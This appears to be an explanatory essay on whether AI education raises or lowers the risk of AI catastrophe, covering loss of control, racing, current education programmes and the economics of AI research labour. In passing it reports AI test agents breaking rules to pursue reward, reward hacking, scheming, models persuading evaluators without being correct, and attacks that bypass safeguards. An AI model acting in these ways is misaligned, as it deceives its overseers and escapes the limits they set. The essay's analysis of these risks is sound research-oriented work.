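# Does Teaching More People About AI Raise or Lower the Risk of Catastrophe?

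## What AI education is and why its effect on risk is disputed

AI education here means any organised teaching about artificial intelligence (AI), from school lessons and public talks to graduate training. Giving it to many more people might make an AI catastrophe less likely or more likely. Some of those who learn about AI will study how to keep it under control, and others will press their governments to regulate it. But some will take jobs building more powerful systems, and a few company directors and defence officials will conclude that their own side has to build them first. Researchers have rarely studied the whole path from education to catastrophe. They have measured a few steps along it and modelled a few others, but only argument supports the rest.

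### The risk in question

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal: it would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Applied to AI, this means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future, and that definition is enough for the dispute about education. Bostrom's own definition is broader, because he also counted a failure ever to develop technological civilisation as an existential disaster. By his definition, a public frightened enough to stop all technology for good would not have avoided such a disaster.

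One route to such an outcome is loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Not every such case would end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also considers futures in which people survive but are marginalised. A system would need both the ability to escape oversight and a tendency to use that ability. The tendency requires no malice. Researchers once trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. A system whose behaviour departs in this way from what people intended is called "misaligned".

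Expert opinions on loss of control in the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) range from implausible to likely. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not yet combine the abilities that loss of control would require robustly enough. By October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) had cited, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, investigations of an incident in which OpenAI's test agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The three researchers took the incident as evidence that some systems already break rules meant to constrain them when they pursue reward.

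The other route is a race, in which developers or states take fewer precautions so as not to fall behind. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans. A rival may win, the competition may start a war, or everyone may lose control of the technology because nobody took the time to make it safe. They point out that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

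### Three kinds of teaching

"Teaching people about AI" covers at least three activities, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from each.

Technical training teaches people to build, adapt or study AI systems, as in a master's course where students write and train a neural network. User literacy means teaching people to use AI tools and judge their output, but not to build the tools. For example, schoolteachers in a workshop might practise instructing a chatbot and checking its answers for invented references. Risk education teaches people how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and what might prevent it. Harvard University hosted one such public event, which included a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of that risk, assuming AI development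 continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after.

Technical training affects risk mainly through the work people do. The master's student, for example, can use her new skill to make AI safer or more powerful. Risk education acts mainly through what people want from politicians, employers and each other, since the Harvard audience left with a changed opinion but presumably no new ability to build anything.

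User literacy is hard to classify because it might raise or lower risk, and both effects are guesses. Competent users may buy more AI services, and the revenue can pay for larger systems. But someone who has caught a chatbot making up a court case may listen more carefully when an engineer objects to putting AI in charge of a power grid.

Real courses also mix the three. A student who wants to study why a model deceives its overseers usually has to learn how models work first, and the same lessons would help her in a job improving models.

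### What trained people go on to do

Capabilities work is research and engineering that makes AI systems more powerful. It includes training larger models and inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues credit inference-time scaling with particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

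Safety work is technical research meant to make AI systems controllable and harmless. Some researchers work on interpretability, examining a model's internal components for signs of dangerous behaviour. Others use one set of AI systems to oversee another, or monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Safety work also includes testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists risk assessment first, including for loss-of-control risk, followed by the design and verification of systems.

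The word "meant" matters in that definition because research intended to make AI safer may not do so. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right but no better at being right. A count of "safety researchers" can therefore overstate how much their work improves safety.

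AI governance is the laws, standards, treaties and company rules that constrain how people build and use AI. Much of it is still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to require such practices by law. Governance needs trained people too, to draft standards and read test results, but it also needs voters and officials who think the issue is worth their time, even if they don't know how to train a model.

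### Differential intellectual progress

The idea that analysts most often apply to this problem was originally about technology rather than education. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers exist and, for some technologies, a single breach of a ban would be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this would mean developing vaccines and antiviral drugs before new biological weapons.

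Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it sooner could help with other problems.

In their 2012 paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea from technology to knowledge. Their term, differential intellectual progress, means giving priority to intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. For AI, progress on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety should outpace progress on capabilities. This wider idea applies to education because a new course can change what people know and think about without producing new technology. But general education spreads knowledge that reduces risk along with knowledge that increases it, and Brian Tomasik called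 it double-edged in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013).

"Outpace" is ambiguous. In a hypothetical field, 1,000 people work on capabilities and 20 on safety, a ratio of 50 to 1. A new training programme adds 100 people to capabilities and 10 to safety. The safety workforce grows by half and the capabilities workforce by a tenth, so the ratio improves to about 37 to 1. Yet the gap between the two groups widens from 980 people to 1,070, and if the extra 100 capabilities workers bring powerful systems forward by a year, safety researchers have a year less to prepare. People who agree on all these figures can still disagree about whether the programme was a success, depending on whether they care about the ratio or the date.

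### Four chains from education to risk

Most of the dispute comes down to four chains of cause and effect. Two lower the risk and two raise it.

- Some people who learn about AI become safety researchers. They find ways to keep advanced systems under control, developers adopt these methods, and the risk falls.
- People who learn about the dangers demand regulation. Legislators pass it, developers comply, and reckless projects slow down or stop.
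- Some people who learn about AI become builders. Capabilities work speeds up, powerful systems arrive sooner, and everyone working on safety or governance has less time.
- People learn how powerful AI could become and want their own company or country to have it first. Rivals respond in kind, and both sides cut caution.

Teaching more people about AI can lower risk by producing safety researchers only if enough of those trained choose safety work over other jobs that need the same skills. Employers must also have places for them, and their extra effort must solve safety problems in time. It is uncertain whether it can. Bengio and colleagues call alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, an open scientific problem, and they cannot tell whether existing lines of research will suffice for more capable systems. Developers must then use what the researchers find,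 even when doing so slows them down. Rendall and colleagues also worry that apparent success in aligning AGI would make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have led people to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

The idea that education could lower risk by building public demand for action is older than the present AI industry. Bostrom wanted to raise public awareness of existential risks to start a constructive political debate about countermeasures, and he thought democracies would struggle to act before a visible disaster unless some of the public already supported action. For this to work, people must come away from risk education worried, stay worried, and care enough for politicians to notice, and the resulting law must be a good one. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they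 act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

The law also has to reach the right people. Bostrom doubted that banning a dangerous technology, even in most countries, would make the world safe if less scrupulous countries kept developing it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that social responses need time and transparency, while a race rewards speed and secrecy. Even people who understand AI can do little about a project they don't know about.

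The argument that training more AI builders raises risk by speeding up development depends first on whether development is short of people. If it is limited by chips, electricity or data instead, another thousand graduates may change little, and developers are relying heavily on computing power, with hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment. Rendall and colleagues note that much AI engineering already relies on AI coding agents, which could make an extra human engineer nearly superfluous or, if she directs a dozen of them, far more valuable than before. The argument also requires that the graduates would not have learned the same things elsewhere, and that it is worse for advanced AI to arrive earlier than later. Most people who worry about loss of control take this last point for granted, but Bostrom argued for early superintelligence in 2002, so it needs defending.

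The wish to win is the hardest of the four to assess, because it depends on which part of the lesson people remember. Holden Karnofsky, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, distinguishes a "caution" frame, in which the worst outcomes come from haste, from a "competition" frame, in which what matters is who develops the technology. The chain holds if teaching about AI leads influential people to adopt the competition frame and their behaviour then changes what rivals do.

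Teaching the danger along with the power may not solve this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model of the contest for AGI in which a higher risk of existential catastrophe does not stop the race. It also draws on work by Growiec and Prettner, who found that people facing a greater existential risk become more impatient and so invest less in reducing it. These results concern idealised actors, and real ministers might behave better or worse. But if the results carry over, a leader could fully understand the risk and still race.

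Ignorance may even offer some protection at present. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have never seen a superintelligent system to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Such policymakers will probably neglect the danger of losing control, but they are also less likely to start a preventive war over a rival's data centres. A course that taught them to take superintelligence seriously could correct that neglect and also remove their reason for restraint.

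## What today's AI education programmes teach, and what they say about catastrophic risk

The large AI education programmes exist to prepare workers, to help people use AI sensibly, or to keep a country ahead of its rivals. Neither the US executive order on AI education nor the European framework for AI lessons in schools lists preventing catastrophe among its purposes. Courses on catastrophic risk reach far fewer people, many of whom can already program.

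### What governments and companies want from AI lessons

President Donald Trump signed the US order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025), on 23 April 2025. It covers everyone from kindergarten pupils to adults who need new skills. It says young people must learn to use AI and to create its next generation to "ensure the United States remains a global leader in this technological revolution". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) states the aim more bluntly, as maintaining "America's global dominance". Both documents apply Karnofsky's competition frame to school policy.

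Most of the order assigns work to federal officials. A task force under the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy must plan a national AI competition for students and teachers. It must also find companies, universities and non-profits to develop online school materials on AI literacy and critical thinking. The Secretary of Education must prioritise AI in teacher-training grants. The Secretary of Labor must expand AI apprenticeships and help high-school students take AI courses and earn certificates. Most pupils can therefore expect to learn how to use AI, while some teenagers get introductory technical training. The order doesn't specify how many hours each pupil should be taught or how many people should be reached, and it leaves the targets for apprenticeships and youth participation to the Secretary of Labor. The White House's *AI education* page describes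 the task force's work on the competition and the partnerships, and again gives "global dominance" as the goal.

The order does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". This is weaker evidence about what teachers will cover than it may seem, because an order to federal agencies is not a syllabus. A teacher with a grant under the order could spend a week on loss of control without breaking any rule, but no clause encourages her to. A programme that opens with global leadership also seems an unlikely source of lessons on slowing down.

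Beijing's education commission, by contrast, has required primary and secondary schools since September 2025 to give pupils at least eight class hours of AI a year. The youngest pupils begin with hands-on activities, older pupils apply AI to schoolwork and daily life, and upper-secondary students go on to applications and innovation. The rule applies only in Beijing. Eight class hours are probably enough for pupils to learn what a chatbot gets wrong but hardly enough to learn how to train one, so this programme, too, mostly teaches user literacy.

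AI companies pay for some of the teaching. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years. The funding comes to less than $60 a teacher, enough for a workshop. All three companies sell the kind of tools the teachers would learn to use.

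Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act makes organisations that supply or use AI systems responsible for the AI literacy of the staff who work with those systems. The Act's definition of AI literacy covers awareness of the harm AI can do as well as skill in using it, but Article 4 prescribes no syllabus or minimum hours. The think tank interface explains that, since an amendment in 2026, organisations must judge for themselves which measures suit their staff, their systems and the setting, and must have reasons for the choice.

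What employees learn about risk will therefore depend on where they work. A bank might teach its loan officers to question a credit score, and a hospital might teach nurses when to overrule an alarm. interface argues that the depth of the training should depend on a worker's role and tasks. By that logic, an engineer who trains the most capable models ought to know a good deal about loss of control, while a payroll clerk needs to know very little. But Article 4 lets the engineer's employer decide how much to teach. interface also found no published evidence that any literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires, so nobody knows how well the duty works even for everyday harms.

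### The European framework for schools

Schools get more detailed guidance. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* reports that the Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, presented a framework for primary and secondary education on 18 June 2026. The framework is not binding, but it feeds into the 2029 round of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which will assess media and AI literacy for the first time. Education ministries care about their PISA results, so the framework may still shape many school timetables.

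According to its abstract, the OECD's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* aims to help young people understand AI, judge its output, use it ethically and creatively, and make informed decisions about its opportunities and risks. This stated purpose concerns citizenship and personal judgement and does not include national leadership. It does mention risks, so the important question is which ones the lessons cover.

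The OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026) sets out 19 competences and gives a classroom example for each at three levels, 57 in all. Pupils check a chatbot's restaurant tips against other sources to find any that are outdated or invented. They ask why facial recognition works better on some groups of people than on others, and whether a discount is worth handing over their browsing history. They search chatbot screenshots for features that keep users hooked, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies. Other examples cover political disinformation, copyright, and the electricity and water that data centres consume.

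None of the 19 competences or 57 examples deals with loss of control, the use of AI to cause mass casualties, or alignment in the technical sense. One competence is about whether a use of AI "aligns with ethical principles and human values", but its examples concern imitations of artists' work, targeted advertising and climate forecasts.

Some of the lessons come close, though. In one, a child plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed criteria, and the class watches what happens when a picture doesn't fit them. This resembles the failure in the experiment with the moved coin, and a teacher who knew that experiment could use the lesson to introduce misaligned AI in ten minutes. Older pupils discuss when a human should override a self-driving car, set checkpoints for work they share with an AI tool, and write their own tests for an AI system. These are small versions of oversight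 and evaluation, which safety researchers also work on. But the framework doesn't mention the possibility that the system might resist the override or behave differently during the test.

It also teaches pupils to avoid phrases such as "AI thinks" or "AI understands". The German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), cites a survey in which 72% of US teenagers had used AI "companions", and some had chosen a serious conversation with one over a conversation with a person. It therefore stresses that AI systems work without consciousness, understanding or intention. This seems a sensible protection against emotional dependence, but it could either raise or lower catastrophic risk. A pupil may conclude that a machine without intentions can't work against its operators, which doesn't follow, as the coin experiment shows. Or the lesson may stop pupils from picturing the evil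 robots of films, which make many people laugh at the idea of catastrophic risk.

The choice of experts may explain part of the gap. The OECD and European Union list experts from universities, public research bodies, education organisations and, until March 2025, the computer maker Lenovo. None came from an organisation devoted to AI safety. CodeAI, the US education non-profit formerly called Code.org, managed the project and the drafting. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries then commented on the draft, and teachers were the largest group of survey respondents.

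Leaving catastrophe out of the framework is defensible, because the framework has to work for six-year-olds and teachers have little time or preparation to teach any of it. In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, only one in three used AI, and almost 40% had received some training on it. If those teachers had to explain deceptive AI systems, the lessons might be worse than none. The defence is weaker for 17-year-olds, who already learn about nuclear weapons and climate change at school.

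*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that skilled users will pick up on their own what courses don't teach them. The researchers asked 960 people in the United States to react to scenarios about a fictional chatbot. The 24 scenarios illustrated 12 ways generative AI goes wrong, and eight experts had checked which failure each one showed. Participants widely recognised failures that are visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often missed failures that reflect developers' earlier decisions, such as what data to collect. The researchers conclude that people can be competent users and still not know about harmful ways in which companies develop the tools.

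The survey covered present-day harms, not extinction, and it did not test the effect of any course. But like those harms, a loss of control would result largely from how developers train a system and when they decide to release it. A lesson in checking a chatbot's answers doesn't teach pupils about either. Li and colleagues report that tests of skill in using AI rarely measure understanding of its effects on society, so test results may not reveal this gap.

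### Courses built around risk

By contrast, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025) describes a graduate course on AI safety that the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught at Harvard in autumn 2025. One week covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Another covered reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scheming, where it hides its real aims from them. That week's reading included the paper behind the coin experiment. Other classes covered attacks that bypass a model's safeguards, methods for looking inside models, and military uses of AI, including the danger of escalation between states.

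Barak planned a broad course from the start. His *Call for suggestions* listed misuse, an arms race, misalignment and loss of control among the topics he wanted to cover, along with bias and surveillance. Later, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he called the result a "tasting menu", with catastrophic risks among its policy topics. Catastrophe was therefore one subject among several, and not the main one every week.

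Students also did a lot of hands-on work, which head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg describes in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. To get in, applicants had to reproduce a result on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow task starts to misbehave in unrelated ones. Halfway through the term, students reproduced a published safety result and added a twist, such as trying it on a different model. About 23 final projects followed, some of them open-ended research. The course combined risk education with technical training, and its entry requirements included proofs, probability, Python and the ability to train a basic neural network.

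That keeps enrolment small. Rinberg counted 274 expressions of interest and about 70 students, half of them experienced undergraduates. In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), the course scored 4.43 out of 5 overall, against a department average of 3.99, although only 35 people answered that question. But this score measures satisfaction, and the students had competed for their places. Some told the staff that the course had confirmed an existing interest in safety rather than changed their direction.

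The course also had close ties to the companies it discussed. Barak works part-time at OpenAI. He disclosed this in the syllabus and added that he would be just as happy to see graduates work on safety for a competitor, a government or a charity. Eight of the ten guest lecturers on the schedule worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One reader of Rinberg's account objected that OpenAI openly wants to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement, and feared that a course so close to the company would dismiss the case against developing it at all. Another replied that the closeness was acceptable if the instructor made clear how controversial such work is. The syllabus gives recursive self-improvement its own week, with sceptical and worried authors on the reading list, which partly addresses the first reader's concern. But some students asked for more time to challenge the guests,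 and a few thought recording the sessions had made people less candid.

Dan Hendrycks created the ML Safety Course at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. ("ML" stands for machine learning, the method behind most current AI.) The course raises existential risk on its first slide. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an oil and gas engineer who worked through the videos, explains that the course treats risk as the product of the hazard, how far people are exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are, and matches each factor to a line of research. Alignment reduces the hazard by giving AI systems better goals, monitoring reduces exposure by detecting dangerous behaviour, and robustness reduces vulnerability by making systems withstand extreme or hostile conditions. A fourth line, systemic safety, covers wider conditions such as cyberdefence.

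The engineer liked the approach but thought its ideas were loosely connected. Being exposed to a hazard normally means being near it, whereas monitoring exposes a hazard in the sense of revealing it. The engineer also redrew the course's diagram of an accident, which has preventive measures on the left and recovery measures on the right, and noticed that the right side would be empty for an existential catastrophe. No one recovers from such a catastrophe, so all the work has to happen beforehand.

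A more awkward complaint was that the part about existential risk was superficial and gave no concrete account of how a catastrophe would come about, while much of the rest dealt with things like image classifiers. The reviewer could not see how better recognition of rotated pictures would help to align a far more powerful system, and thought some of the techniques looked like ordinary improvements to AI under another name. Thomas Woodside, who had helped to create the course, replied that models hardened against hostile inputs tend to be less accurate, so at least that technique isn't just capabilities work. He agreed that the picture exercises don't carry over directly, but thought they could still teach something about robustness in general. The reviewer admitted to having no work experience in machine learning, so the review is a poor guide to the quality of the research. It is still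 rather useful as evidence that an outsider can finish a course with existential risk on its first slide without being able to say how the catastrophe would happen.

Both courses are aimed at people who want to do technical work, or at least understand it. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) propose a five-point plan for Africa that includes promoting AI literacy and awareness among the general public, alongside an African AI safety institute and an annual forum of the African Union. They found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

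This proposal is unusual because it makes public literacy part of a safety programme instead of a jobs programme. Segun and colleagues count existential risks as part of AI safety and distinguish immediate risks from remote ones that could be catastrophic. But the dangers they describe in detail are the more immediate ones: police cameras that governments could use against their opponents, altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election, and AI-generated hate speech during the war in Tigray. A campaign with these priorities would teach people about real harms and might make them want regulation, but it wouldn't necessarily teach them much about losing control of AI. It is also still a proposal and has no pupils yet.

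### How much of each kind

Nobody has published a census of AI education by type, so any ranking is an estimate, but the difference in scale is fairly clear. If a city with a million pupils followed Beijing's minimum of eight class hours a year, it would provide eight million pupil-hours annually. Harvard's course had 70 students and 13 classes of just under three hours, or about 2,500 student-hours. If a thousand universities ran the same course, the total would be about 2.5 million student-hours, less than a third of that city's annual total.

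User literacy is almost certainly the largest of the three kinds of teaching, and technical training comes second. The US order funds both. The European framework emphasises user literacy but includes a small technical part, in which pupils might design a model that warns neighbours with asthma about bad air. The OECD and European Union state that this part is not meant to produce commercial products.

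Risk education, which here means teaching about catastrophe, is by far the smallest kind of AI education. It would look much larger if it included lessons on bias, privacy and disinformation, and a government could then truthfully say that its schools teach the risks of AI even if no pupil had heard of loss of control. The fullest teaching on catastrophe goes to students who can already train a neural network and could therefore work in either safety or capabilities. The voters whose demand for regulation is supposed to lower the risk mostly learn everyday skills, such as checking an AI's claim that a restaurant is still open.

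## Whether more trained people speed up AI development

A technical course can bring powerful AI closer only through what its graduates do afterwards. Suppose that 10,000 students finish such a course in one year. Most of those who go on to work with AI will apply existing models, perhaps at a bank or a hospital, and a few dozen will join the companies that build the most powerful systems. Some of these few dozen would have been hired anyway, because a determined programmer can learn the same material from free videos. Others will take jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good. That might leave 20 people whose work on those systems would not have been done without the course. The numbers are hypothetical, but for the same reasons, most graduates of any real course will not add to the work on the most powerful systems.

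The frontier companies are fairly small employers, but they have grown very fast. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* puts the workforce of each leading American developer in the single-digit thousands. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the companies' staff numbers rose two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, much faster than a university can expand a degree programme. Companies that can hire at this rate are probably not short of applicants, although they may be short of very good ones.

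### The research production function

How much the 20 extra people add depends on what else research needs. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. In AI research the main inputs are labour and computing power, or "compute". The output is better algorithms, which let a model reach a given level of ability with less compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this version:

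$$\text{rate of progress} = \theta \, A^{\phi} \, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of today's algorithms, *L* is research labour, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and θ is a scaling constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and a value below 1 means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1. When λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles progress, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes", a term from economics.

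The function *F* combines labour and compute into a single quantity of research effort:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is well above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing cleverer, smaller experiments. If σ is close to zero, every idea needs its own large experiment, and extra researchers mostly wait for compute. Each input has diminishing returns while the other stays fixed, but they set in far more abruptly when σ is low.

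In a simple example, *K* and *L* both equal 1 and labour has a weight of one third. That weight is roughly realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In a company that spends efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. If compute is the bottleneck, with σ at 0.2, hiring 10% more researchers raises research effort from 1 to (0.667 + 0.333 × 1.1⁻⁴)^(−1/4), or about 1.028. This is a gain of only 2.8%, and any duplication of work would reduce it further.

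The following table repeats the calculation for larger increases and for other values of σ, always with the same amount of compute.

| Researchers | Gain if σ = 0.2 | Gain if σ = 1 | Gain if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Twice as many | 10% | 26% | 30% |
| Ten times as many | 11% | 115% | 218% |

The value of σ hardly matters if the research workforce grows by 10%, but if it grows tenfold, research effort could barely rise or could triple, depending on σ. Education can plausibly add a few per cent to the workforce, whereas AI systems that work as researchers might multiply it. The argument about whether compute is a bottleneck is therefore mostly about AI labour, and it matters less for the effect of teaching people.

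Even the 3% gain brings powerful AI forward by very little. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort triples every year, so a company that gains 3% today has the effort it would otherwise have had about ten days later. The lead doesn't compound as long as discoveries keep getting harder to find, so with a research workforce 10% larger than it would have been, AI reaches each later level of ability roughly ten days early. Adding the 20 graduates to a frontier workforce of 10,000 would bring each level forward by about five hours.

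This arithmetic is based on average researchers, but research talent is very uneven. One of the 20 might have an idea that saves everyone a year, and a course that reached a few exceptional students could matter more than one that trained thousands of competent ones. The arithmetic also depends on recent growth continuing. If companies could no longer triple their effort every year, the same 3% would save more than ten days.

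### How far researchers can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee.

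When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that labour and compute can easily replace each other. But researchers in 2024 had to test ideas on far larger models than researchers in 2016, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When they allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

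The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. A constant error in that ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would. The assumption makes the second estimate especially fragile, because it puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation. The headcounts also mix researchers with sales and office staff.

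A year later Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these results inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, but admit this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. No company has published such a survey, so the best available estimates of σ still range from about zero to 2.58.

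### Frontier research and diffusion

Most people who learn to work with AI help spread existing AI through the rest of the economy, a process called diffusion, and never work on training a frontier model. Diffusion requires far more people than frontier research does.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology (one that many industries can use, such as electricity or computing) is the one that spreads it most widely. He thinks history contradicts the common view that the country that makes the key inventions, or dominates the new industry around them, pulls ahead. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine-based manufacturing more widely, helped by a large supply of ordinary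 mechanical engineers. A century later Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, but American businesses in general made better use of computers.

If Ding's argument applies to AI, the country with the most engineers who can adapt a model to a factory or a hospital will have the advantage, even if another country has the best laboratory. That is a strong reason to teach AI engineering at ordinary universities as well as famous ones. But Ding's evidence comes from a handful of countries and from changes that took decades. The pattern may also not hold if AI takes over the research that improves it, which none of the technologies he studied could do.

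Free software has already made the base of people who can work on AI much broader. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed 23 people who work with machine learning, all of whom relied on open-source tools. These tools standardise the work. A decade earlier, handling a model with a million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, took serious engineering. By the time of the interviews, anyone with the right hardware could download a model with over 170 billion. The tools also speed up experiments, since a package that summarises a network's structure can save hours of debugging. A teacher can now get a class to working code in a few lessons, and the students can continue with the same software that professionals use.

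The communities around these tools link the spread of AI skills to frontier development. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell heard of several major contributors who started as ordinary users and later got jobs at the organisations behind the software. Large companies fund open-source tools partly to find such recruits and partly to influence which hardware and methods others adopt. A course for future hospital engineers can therefore contribute to frontier research indirectly, if one of them fixes a fault in a popular package and a recruiter notices.

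The same feedback affects which kind of AI people learn to build. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell found over 15,000 job advertisements on Indeed that mentioned deep learning, the method behind today's frontier systems, compared with 40 for probabilistic programming and 8 for automated planning. They argue that good tools and plentiful jobs, not only its scientific merits, have attracted researchers to deep learning. Courses that follow the job market will reinforce this. That could matter for safety, because engineers can formally prove that some conventional software, such as flight software, is free of certain faults, but deep learning offers no such guarantee.

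Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell also criticise production functions for usually treating each input as independent of the others. Better software makes both students and chips more productive, so an analyst who counts only people and compute will miss part of what a larger community contributes.

Diffusion can speed up frontier development indirectly, by raising developers' revenue. An engineer who installs a scheduling system in a hospital doesn't change the underlying model, but the hospital pays for the model, and the developer can spend the money on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their analysis, with more capable AI bringing in more revenue, which pays for compute that makes the next model more capable. In the small example above, 10% more compute raises research effort by 6% or 7%, about twice as much as 10% more researchers would. The extra compute also allows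 a larger training run. If thousands of trained engineers raise AI spending across the economy, they could speed up frontier development more than the few graduates who go to work at frontier developers.

It is unclear how strong this loop is. Cunningham and colleagues report that developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but that outside investors still finance most of their spending. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Those firms may lack people who know how to use AI, in which case more training could raise developers' revenue a great deal. Or the tools may not have been much use to them yet, and training would change little. Local opposition, as well as money, limits compute. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre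 projects in the first three months of 2026.

Training more people also creates a more direct danger, because more of them can modify powerful, openly released models. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell point out that users can combine such models, so doubling the number available may more than double the potential harm. They therefore want open-source communities to learn early to be cautious about releasing models. A programming course could teach this with almost no extra effort.

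### When AI systems do the research

AI does a growing share of AI research, which a count of human researchers leaves out. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One step below full autonomy, the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of the work with full autonomy.

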